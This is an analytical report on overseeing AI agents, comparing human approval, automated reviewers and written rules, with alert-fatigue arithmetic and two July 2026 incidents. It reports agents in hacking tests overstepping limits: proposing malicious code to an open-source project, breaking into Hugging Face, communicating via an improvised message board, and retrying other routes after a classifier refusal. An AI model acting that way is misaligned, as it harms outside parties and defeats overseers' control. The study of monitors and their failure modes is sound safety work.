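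Silverlock acknowledges that data can still leak if an attacker controls an approved destination, if the permitted format is too broad, or if the agent finds a route outside the controls. For some information, even a small leak is unacceptable. A hospital that couldn't tolerate the release of a single patient's file would have to keep all patient files away from the agent and have a person do the work that needed them.

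## Which arrangement stops more harmful actions

Two experiments from August 2026 compare people with automated review, and their results appear to conflict. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused about one dangerous command in seven, while auto mode blocked almost nine in ten. In Ting Yan's experiment, people who approved every action themselves stopped slightly more overreach than people with an automated reviewer, and people who wrote their own rules stopped the least.

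### Anthropic's paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one routine prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

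The testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, the testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands (937 − 800), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
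|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A cautious company might use both checks, with a person approving whatever auto mode lets through. On these figures, this would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937 (89.6% instead of 89.0%). The person would also have had to answer a prompt for every harmless command.

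The person adds so little partly because testers and auto mode tended to miss the same harmful commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the harmful commands that auto mode blocked but only six (5.2%) of the 116 it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. But these testers answered every prompt in the session, and someone who sees only a few prompts a week may read them more carefully.

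The study also measured approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through that many prompts may have been the fastest to click from the start, in which case fatigue accounts for only part of the drop.

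Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. If testers had done as well throughout a session as they did early on, they would have refused about 179 commands and still missed five out of six. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found similarly poor detection in another experiment, where only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that someone had turned an agent against them.

Anthropic sells auto mode and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and approving a risky command in a test environment is less careless than approving it on a company's live system. All the tasks involved coding. The commands were also plainly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about actions whose danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's March figures suggest that its classifier has more trouble with those actions.

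The announcement also leaves out how often testers and auto mode stopped harmless commands in the same sessions. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. But these problems can't fully explain a gap of 75 percentage points, at least for obviously dangerous commands and people who click through prompts. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about the security of coding agents, accepts that repeatedly asking people to confirm actions doesn't make them safe, but points out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

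### Yan's simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan studied 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through 18 scripted actions over one simulated day. The assistant organized an inbox and calendar, got its user to the airport and finished the trip plans.

Eleven of the actions were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The assistant tried to:

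- call the airport to confirm the flight;
- add $12 travel insurance;
- buy a $25 airport lounge pass;
- permanently delete an old work timesheet;
- read recent bank transactions;
- read private messages;
- post publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, which had 44 people, an automated reviewer let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant. In the third, 35 people first set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

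People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of attempts to overreach, people with the reviewer blocked 53.9%, and people with their own rules blocked about 40% (97 of 245). Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups, so no group got these results by refusing nearly everything.

| | Approved every action | Had an automated reviewer | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach attempts | 238 | 308 | 245 |
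| Refused by the participant | 142 | 166 | 66 |
| Blocked by a "never" rule | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Approved by the participant | 96 | 142 | 133 |
| Run under an "allow" rule | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Yan's reviewer could only allow an action or send it to the participant, and it sent all seven overreach actions to the participant. People therefore decided every one of them, with or without the reviewer, so the gap between 59.6% and 53.9% does not show that people outperformed a machine. The gap could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

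The reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 without approving any overreach itself, but participants don't seem to have used the attention they saved to refuse more. If the reviewer had refused everything it passed to participants, it would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also three of the eleven actions the job required, including the ride to the airport. Anthropic's auto mode does refuse actions itself, so Yan tested a different arrangement.

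### Why the rule writers blocked least

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". With most rules set to "ask", 199 of the 245 overreach attempts prompted the participant for a decision. Participants approved two-thirds of these prompts, which accounted for 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

"Never" rules blocked all 31 overreach attempts they covered, but they also blocked 11 actions that the job required. This shows why someone might prefer "ask" for a category as broad as spending money. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreach actions and nothing else, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known that every such request would turn out to be unnecessary.

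People also sometimes approved actions like ones they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how an assistant should handle examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to an example, then chose "ask" as the rule and was prompted to approve a matching overreach action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or found it easier to agree when the assistant was waiting.

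Rule writers approved 66.8% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked to approve every action. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so didn't see those prompts. But even if the 31 automatic blocks count as refusals, about 60% of overreach still ran for the rule writers, compared with about 40% for the people asked about every action. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's experiment can't test that explanation, and participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

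This is evidence against asking ordinary users to choose between three settings for very broad categories, but much weaker evidence against rules that a security team writes and tests. The refund agent's policy checked the payee, the amount and the delivery date, whereas Yan's participants couldn't set a rule like "pay for what I asked for, and nothing else". Yan also suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to familiar recipients but asking about new ones.

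The study has other weaknesses. Yan is its only author, the average session took about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or messages were at risk. Yan at first assigned participants to the three arrangements at random, then recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. The extra recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the main result. Among the 94 eligible participants recruited before then, rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything, compared with 20 points in the full sample after adjustment, but only 16 of the 94 were rule writers. In the full sample, rule writers also blocked less than people with the reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

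### Reconciling the two results

People refused 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study and 59.6% of overreaching actions in Yan's. People in both studies answered the prompts by hand, so the automated reviewer did not cause this difference.

The wording of the prompts probably accounts for much of the difference. Yan's prompts described each action in a plain sentence, such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in a command. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how strongly a prompt's content can affect decisions. Their volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, 43.3% when it added the exact details, and 32.5% when it also added the user's original instruction and a full log. They approved 24.2% when the prompt explained the consequence, although the drop from 32.5% could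 be due to chance.

Volunteers refused more legitimate requests with the new prompt (14.2%) than with the short description (8.3%). The new prompt also didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the new prompt.

The frequency of harmful requests may matter as much as the wording:

| Study and prompt | Harmful requests per person | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
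|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command | One in a session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, plain sentence | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, new prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Someone who has just refused two strange requests has a reason to look closely at the next one. Anthropic's testers had no such warning, which made their sessions more realistic in this respect. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, people responding at the rates for Hossain and colleagues' best prompt would refuse about 142 harmless requests and have a 76% chance of catching the harmful one. A developer would probably start reading less critically, or turn the prompts off, long before the harmful request arrived.

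Session length explains less, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands, more than 40 points below Yan's participants. The effect of stakes is harder to judge because neither study put anything real at risk. Yan's participants could at least imagine someone reading their own messages, while Anthropic's testers were looking after an environment that belonged to the study.

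The tasks also required different knowledge. Anyone can decide whether they want an airport lounge pass, but judging whether a command will delete something important takes technical knowledge and often some investigation. People are therefore better at judging what they want, while a machine may be better at judging what a command does. For the payment agent, it would make sense to ask the finance manager about an invoice for broken parts and have a machine review the agent's shell commands.

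The studies also define failure differently. Nobody running a normal project would have wanted the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. But in Yan's study, 88% of the people asked to approve each action allowed the call to the airport, and many of them probably thought it was helpful. Only 21% allowed the public post about travelling, and participants in this group blocked about 68% of all overreach other than the call. Some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures may have been reasonable decisions to authorise something extra.

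### What happens in ordinary use

Anthropic's usage figures, with 97% of permission prompts approved and 39% of plans rejected, don't show how carefully people read the prompts or plans. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.5%. OpenAI's comparable figure, a 99.1% approval rate for Auto-review, has a similar weakness. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had approved, so it shows how rarely Auto-review would have refused those requests, but not whether the users were right to approve them. The tester study is much better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

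Anthropic also compared the damage in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant deleting rows from a live database and 10 meant leaking a company's entire source code.

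Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, though, so the comparison could mislead if the safety systems flag one mode more readily than the other. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would look worse whenever the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rate for either mode.

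Users also choose their mode, and the choice may depend on the work. Kunsman, the engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible, and auto mode will look safer than it is. But auto mode also lets an agent work longer without interruption, which gives it more chances to do damage in each session. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference auto mode caused.

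### Tests of automated reviewers by outsiders

Anthropic brought in two outside organisations to attack auto mode. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Apollo had not shared, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

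Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection by trying each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer stops attacks, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, and in the meantime prefers to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

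University researchers measured a higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in the spring on tasks that were deliberately vague about the limits of the agent's authority. Auto mode missed about four-fifths of the actions that exceeded those limits, partly because many of them never reached the classifier. The classifier also flagged nearly a third of the acceptable actions that did reach it. Ji and colleagues say their results differ from Anthropic's March figures because the tasks were different. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The study is still a good reason not to assume a miss rate of 17% or 11% when instructions are vague.

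*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated approvers on 682 coding tasks. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks without any approval step, and in 14.8% to 18.8% with approvers that judged only the text of requests and commands. The text often doesn't reveal what a command will do. For example, the same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a script it runs.

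Wu and colleagues' own approver runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection, then checks which files the command changed and what it tried to contact. The approver then either keeps the result or restores the previous state. With this approver, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.7%. In another set of tests, each dangerous task was paired with a harmless one that had the same request and command. The approver wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it couldn't check the command's effects and 1.0% when it could.

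The inventors of the winning system ran these tests, and they ran auto mode with models from other companies, so auto mode's score may not match the product's. They also didn't test against an attacker who had adapted to their method. But the pattern resembles what Hossain and colleagues found with people, who made better decisions when they could see what an action would lead to. A reviewer's information may therefore matter as much as whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

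Hossain and colleagues also tested a check that tracks where the contents of each file came from and compares the proposed action with the user's restriction. It doesn't need a person or a language model to make each decision. When the check could only monitor actions, one agent carried out harmful actions in 52 of 120 attack runs and another in 58. When it could block actions, these counts fell to six and seven, but each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

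This is encouraging for people who favour written rules, because the check enforced a restriction that someone had set beforehand. But the restriction had to be precise enough for software to apply, and the check needed a complete record of what the agent had done. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed to 76.7%.

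None of these tests of automated approvers had people judge the same actions. A tired developer might also have failed on the tasks that auto mode failed on in Ji and colleagues' test.

### A trial that would settle the matter

A fair trial would give every arrangement the same harmful requests. An independent team could recruit developers and office workers, have them use agents on their own projects for several weeks, and randomly assign them to one of four groups:

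- a person approves every consequential action, with prompts that explain its effects;
- an automated reviewer allows or refuses actions itself;
- an automated reviewer handles routine actions and passes doubtful ones to a person;
- a specialist team writes and tests rules beforehand, without seeing the trial's harmful requests.

The team would occasionally insert test requests, which would never run. Some would be plainly dangerous, like those in Anthropic's study, and others would go a little beyond the task, like Yan's. The team should also include harmless requests that look suspicious, so that an arrangement couldn't score well by refusing everything. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, as employees do with simulated phishing emails. Knowing about the tests might make them more alert than usual, but it would affect every group.

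Test requests should be rare, perhaps two a week among hundreds of real ones, and the team could vary their frequency to measure how quickly attention fades. The team could also show some participants a raw command and others a plain sentence describing the same action, which would separate the effect of wording from the effect of the task. Afterwards, participants would say whether they had wanted each action, so that a call to the airport they had wanted wouldn't count as a failure.

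A gap as wide as the one Anthropic found would show up almost at once. The difference between a good reviewer and well-designed prompts or rules is smaller and would take longer to detect. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an arrangement that stops 85% of harmful requests from one that stops 90% would take about 700 harmful requests per group. If each person faced eight over four weeks, each group would need at least 85 people, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

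The trial should also record how much damage each missed harmful action would have done, both with the agent's normal access and with spending caps, delayed deletion and restricted credentials in place. An arrangement that stops fewer harmful actions could still be safer if the ones it misses are easy to undo.

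## Whether people can review alerts and act in time

An alert is useful only if someone reads it, understands it and acts in time to limit the harm. Automated reviewers, written rules and limits on access all depend on someone doing this at some point. For example, a daily cap on refunds slows a loss, but someone still has to notice the loss to end it. Only a company whose staff approve every action beforehand could do without alerts, and few companies can afford that.

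### What a reviewer has to do

The morning after the payment agent makes nine payments to a newly approved supplier, a finance employee opens the alert and first has to decide how urgent it is. She should judge that mainly by what she can still prevent, so a tenth payment waiting in the queue matters more than the nine already sent. If the software raised a separate alert for each payment, she should treat them as one case.

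She then has to reconstruct what happened. Infosecurity Magazine says the records should show who owns the agent, which identity it used, what it was allowed to do at that moment, why the policy allowed this action, and what the agent had read beforehand. Here the log shows that every payment matched the allow rule because the supplier was on the list, so she needs to find out who added the supplier and whether the invoices match anything the company ordered.

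If the person reviewing the alert can't tell within a few minutes whether the payments are fraudulent, she can pause payments to that supplier while she investigates. An honest supplier would be paid a day late. If the payments are fraudulent, she also has to revoke the agent's credentials and cancel its queued actions, since it may be acting on planted instructions.

Finally, someone has to correct the rule. After a fraud, the company might add a weekly limit for new suppliers. If the payments were for a new warehouse, it might adjust the anomaly rule so that similar payments don't raise another alert. That change should be narrow, because turning off alerts for all new suppliers would also hide fraud.

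Large organisations divide the work of reviewing alerts among the staff of a security operations centre, a team that monitors computer systems for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes an arrangement in which junior analysts sort alerts first, a second tier investigates incidents, and a third looks for threats that raised no alert. Infosecurity Magazine suggests a simple test for any company, in which staff pick one consequential action that an agent took last week and try to explain it using only existing records.

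### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A check misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the error rates Anthropic reported for its classifier in March 2026. The company sends every flagged action to a person.

The check flags about eight of the ten harmful actions. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 4,000, so only about one alert in 480 is real. If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

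*h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*]

At five minutes each, these alerts take 334 hours a day to review. That is full-time work for 42 people on eight-hour shifts.

| Miss rate | False positive rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 8.5% | 9.3 | 85,000 | 7,084 |
| 17% | 0.4% | 8.3 | 4,000 | 334 |
| 17% | 0.04% | 8.3 | 400 | 34 |
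| 17% | 0.004% | 8.3 | 40 | 4 |

With a tenfold lower false positive rate, reviewing the alerts would take 34 hours, which four or five people could manage, and about one alert in 49 would be real. But reducing false alarms can also mean missing more harmful actions. The top row uses the figures for Anthropic's fast filter alone. Adding the reasoning stage removes about 81,000 false alerts a day in this example, but the check then misses about one more harmful action.

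This result depends heavily on the assumption that ten of the million actions are harmful. If 1,000 were harmful, about one alert in six would be real. Anthropic measured its error rates on coding work, so they may not hold for an agent that pays invoices.

Review can be worth the money even when only one alert in 480 is real. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out that a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation have very different costs. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, the company spends about $20,000 a day, or $2,400 for each real alert. That is worth paying to save a live database, but not to stop a $200 refund. The money is also wasted if the reviewer doesn't recognise the real alert or reaches it too late.

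Late review matters less if the software holds flagged actions until someone reviews them, although a backlog then delays harmless work. If an action has already run, any damage it causes can continue until someone reaches the alert.

### When refusals go back to the agent

Claude Code avoids most of this load because it returns refusals to the agent and involves a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

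In the example, most of the 4,000 false alarms would only make the agent retry once. If the classifier wrongly refused 10% of those retries, and 10% of the retries after that, about 40 cases a day would reach a person. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take a little over three hours instead of 334. The limit of 20 would rarely matter, since a session with no harmful actions would average about 5,000 actions before reaching 20 mistaken refusals.

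But an agent can also try again after the classifier stops a harmful action. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, an agent that tries two different harmful routes has a 31% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.83²). This assumes that the classifier's mistakes on the two routes are unrelated, which they may not be. Even so, an agent looking for another route is in effect looking for one that the classifier will accept.

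Patterns across sessions are harder to see too. Fifty agents might each try once to open the same payroll file, be refused and move on. No session would reach a limit on refusals, so nobody would have to ask why they all tried to open it. Claude Code notifies the user of each refusal, but a developer who turned on auto mode to avoid interruptions may not read the notices. If each agent had a different user, each user would see only one notice.

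Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent shouldn't treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route unless people can see and govern the change. A company could provide this oversight with little effort by collecting blocked requests from all its agents and having someone read the most common kinds each week. The review would also show which harmless actions the classifier repeatedly blocks.

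### What security teams manage today

Security operations centres have faced this problem for years. In a 2026 survey by the Ponemon Institute, the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, close to the number in the example, and had seven people to handle them. According to TechSpective (2026), these teams investigated 37% of the alerts. If all seven people spent an eight-hour day on nothing else, they would have about two minutes for each alert they investigated.

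If each alert took five minutes, the same seven people would review 672 a day. In the million-action example, they would open on average between one and two of the eight real alerts each day if they picked at random.

Crogl, which sells AI tools for security teams, commissioned the Ponemon survey. Another vendor, Prophet Security, has published two surveys. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) reports an average of 960 alerts a day, 40% of which were never investigated. A year later, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) put the uninvestigated share at 28%. The drop could be due to AI tools, which 96% of the later respondents were using or evaluating, or to a different mix of respondents.

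In the later survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had become a serious incident. This shows that ignored alerts can matter, but not what share of them were real. The surveys agree that many alerts go unread, but they disagree about the size of the problem, and the vendors have an interest in making it look large.

One remedy is to group alerts. In risk-based alerting, which dates from 2018, software correlates alerts and sends them for manual review only when together they indicate high-risk activity. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) collects results from centres that adopted it. One reported that its true positive rate rose from 7.07% to 33%, and another reported 80% fewer alerts. An 80% cut would leave the company in the example with about 800 alerts and 67 hours of review a day, if a grouped alert took no longer to review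 than a single one.

The centres reported these results themselves, and the results cover only the alerts that analysts still see. A centre could improve both figures by raising its threshold so high that it excluded real attacks, so it also needs to know what the threshold filters out.

Sorting alerts by severity has the same weakness. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on a vendor's data, estimates that the average organisation fails to investigate about 54 real threats a year that are among the alerts teams have learned to put last. The article calls this 1% of 450,000 alerts, but 1% would be 4,500, so the estimate needs explaining before anyone relies on it.

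Software can also close alerts by itself. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' past decisions, closes harmless alerts and escalates critical ones, with a low reported miss rate. Such a system could also learn the analysts' bad habits. If tired analysts routinely closed alerts about small payments, the software would too, and a test that treated the analysts' decisions as correct wouldn't reveal the mistake.

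Analysts may also trust such tools too readily. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* reports that 79% of centres use AI tools but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. Elastic, which sells security software, warns that analysts who use AI without a procedure for checking it get confidently worded, well-formatted answers that nobody challenges.

### Why people miss rare harm

A person who spends five minutes on each alert can review 96 in an eight-hour day. At a rate of one real alert in 480, that person would see about one real alert per working week. A reviewer who closed every alert without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time.

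Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They stop searching sooner, because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find, and they want stronger evidence before they report something. Rested people can make these mistakes too, so shorter shifts wouldn't solve the problem.

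The effect may be smaller for alerts than for luggage, because an analyst can check other records, ask a colleague or reopen a case the next day. It could also be larger, because a harmful payment may look exactly like a harmless one until someone checks the invoice. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment* attributes alert fatigue to a combination of volume, false alarms and time pressure, all of which are present here.

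Rarity may also be part of the reason why Anthropic's testers refused a much smaller share of harmful requests than Yan's participants did.

Airports plant images of fake weapons in the X-ray stream to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch. A company could also plant test alerts. Adding 40 a day to the 4,000 in the example would raise the share of alerts worth catching from one in 480 to about one in 84. The tests would add more than three hours of review a day, and the company would learn how many of them its reviewers miss.

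### Two incidents in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their public release. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise with open internet access and with the developers' filters against misuse turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The team running the exercise began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project.

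AISI declared an incident and stopped all related tests. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and manual analysis, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs.

The hour is impressive, but it is counted from the alert. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so up to three days may have passed before anyone at AISI noticed. AISI says its general monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the exercise could have flagged or blocked it sooner. Outside AISI, a maintainer of the open-source project had spotted the malicious code and refused it.

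The other incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was also testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards turned off. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. | Responders traced it to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. |
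| 5 July | After an internal service failed, OpenAI's responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level. | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July. |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected several signals and revealed an intrusion. | Hugging Face removed the intruder and disclosed the incident on 16 July. |
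| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the disclosure. | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of internal accounts. | Staff began investigating. They saw no link to Hugging Face yet. |
| 20 July | OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. | They contacted Hugging Face, connected the two cases and blocked the test from running. |

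OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when the two teams made contact. But the agents had spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's network, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. Much of that time fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

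At OpenAI, 23 days passed between the June alert and the discovery of the link. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online without permission a month before that alert. OpenAI says that in early July its incident response leaders still didn't appreciate how significant the agents' messages were, and that with hindsight some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

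On 27 June, people investigated a real alert and identified the right test, but they let the test continue, so the false positive rate doesn't explain what happened. Scanning a network may have seemed normal to them for an agent whose job was to hack something. If so, they misjudged what it was authorised to do. Better sorting would have brought the alert to the same people, who might have made the same decision.

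Comparing the two organisations' speed is therefore a little unfair. AISI's staff found an attack on an outside project, which was plainly unacceptable, while OpenAI's first alert concerned activity inside its own network. AISI could also end the problem by stopping one exercise. Still, three days and 23 days are both very long delays when software acts within seconds. In another case involving an Australian government portal, the agency concerned received notice 12 weeks after an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access.

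OpenAI has since changed what staff are expected to do when they are unsure about an alert. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on duty on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

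### Is review at machine speed a formality?

People who think review can work want software to handle the parts that must be done quickly. Hugging Face's experience gives them some support. The intruding agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need over 140 hours to read it, but Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack and says this took hours instead of days.

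Automatically pausing an agent as soon as it triggers a serious alert would help more. A slow review would then delay the agent's work, but the damage wouldn't grow while the alert waited. The company couldn't do this for all 4,000 false alerts a day, because its agents would hardly get anything done. If 1% of them were rated serious enough to cause a pause, and each pause lasted half an hour, the agents would lose a total of 20 hours a day, which a company that runs thousands of agents could probably tolerate.

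Sampling is a less promising way to find harm that raised no alert. In the example, between one and two harmful actions a day get past the check. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen actions every day would find one about once every 16 years. If all the missed actions were among 10,000 that moved money or deleted data, and the reviewer sampled only those, they would find one about every two months. Sampling works much better for frequent mistakes, such as a rule that blocks legitimate refunds.

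Sceptics reply that a person who has two minutes for an alert, and reads a summary written by one AI model about another, isn't really deciding anything. They say the reviewer will nearly always accept the recommendation, because it is nearly always right and checking it would take far longer than two minutes. The company can then say that a human reviewed the action, even though the human had no practical chance of noticing a mistake. Some harm also happens too fast for any reviewer to stop, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

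The sceptics are right that people cannot review alerts and act in time when harm takes seconds or when reviewers get hundreds of alerts a day. Their case is weaker when harm develops over days, as it did in both July incidents. The OpenAI agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face on 27 June, and one person with the authority to stop the test, and a rule that favoured stopping, might have prevented the intrusion. It therefore makes sense to use blocks and delays for quick, irreversible actions and to have reviewers examine only a small number of suspicious patterns.

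How far review can go beyond that is a question companies could settle by measurement, and the usual statistics don't help much. The number of alerts closed and the time to close them both improve when people stop reading. These would say more:

- **The share of planted harmful alerts that reviewers catch.** The test alerts have to be about as rare as real ones. If reviewers catch most of them after weeks of false alarms, the charge of formality fails.
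- **How often reviewers reject a wrong recommendation.** A company can attach "harmless" to a planted alert that is plainly harmful. Reviewers who accept nearly all such recommendations add very little to the software.
- **What grouping and automatic closing hide.** A separate team would investigate a sample of the alerts that analysts never saw, with enough time to do it properly.
- **The time from the first harmful action until the agent can do nothing more.** On this measure AISI's response could have taken up to three days, and the company should also record how much of the damage was already done when the alert appeared.
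- **The cost of mistaken pauses.** If it is low, a company can pause agents on weaker evidence and give its reviewers more time.

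## How workload and required skills change

Automatic enforcement spares people many small decisions, but the extra time helps reviewers only if they know what to look for. The decisions that remain are usually harder, and people get less practice for them.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day. A developer can answer 95 of them in ten seconds each, and the other five take five minutes each, for a total of about 41 minutes. If software answers the 95 easy requests, the developer's work drops by almost 40%, to 25 minutes. But the developer's average decision now takes five minutes instead of about 25 seconds. If the developer uses the time saved to run three such agents, the hard decisions take 75 minutes a day.

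Some developers do expand their work this way. Kai Zhou, the engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once.

### What 203 developers reported

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83% said agents reduced their workload, and 72% said agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and this level of demand.

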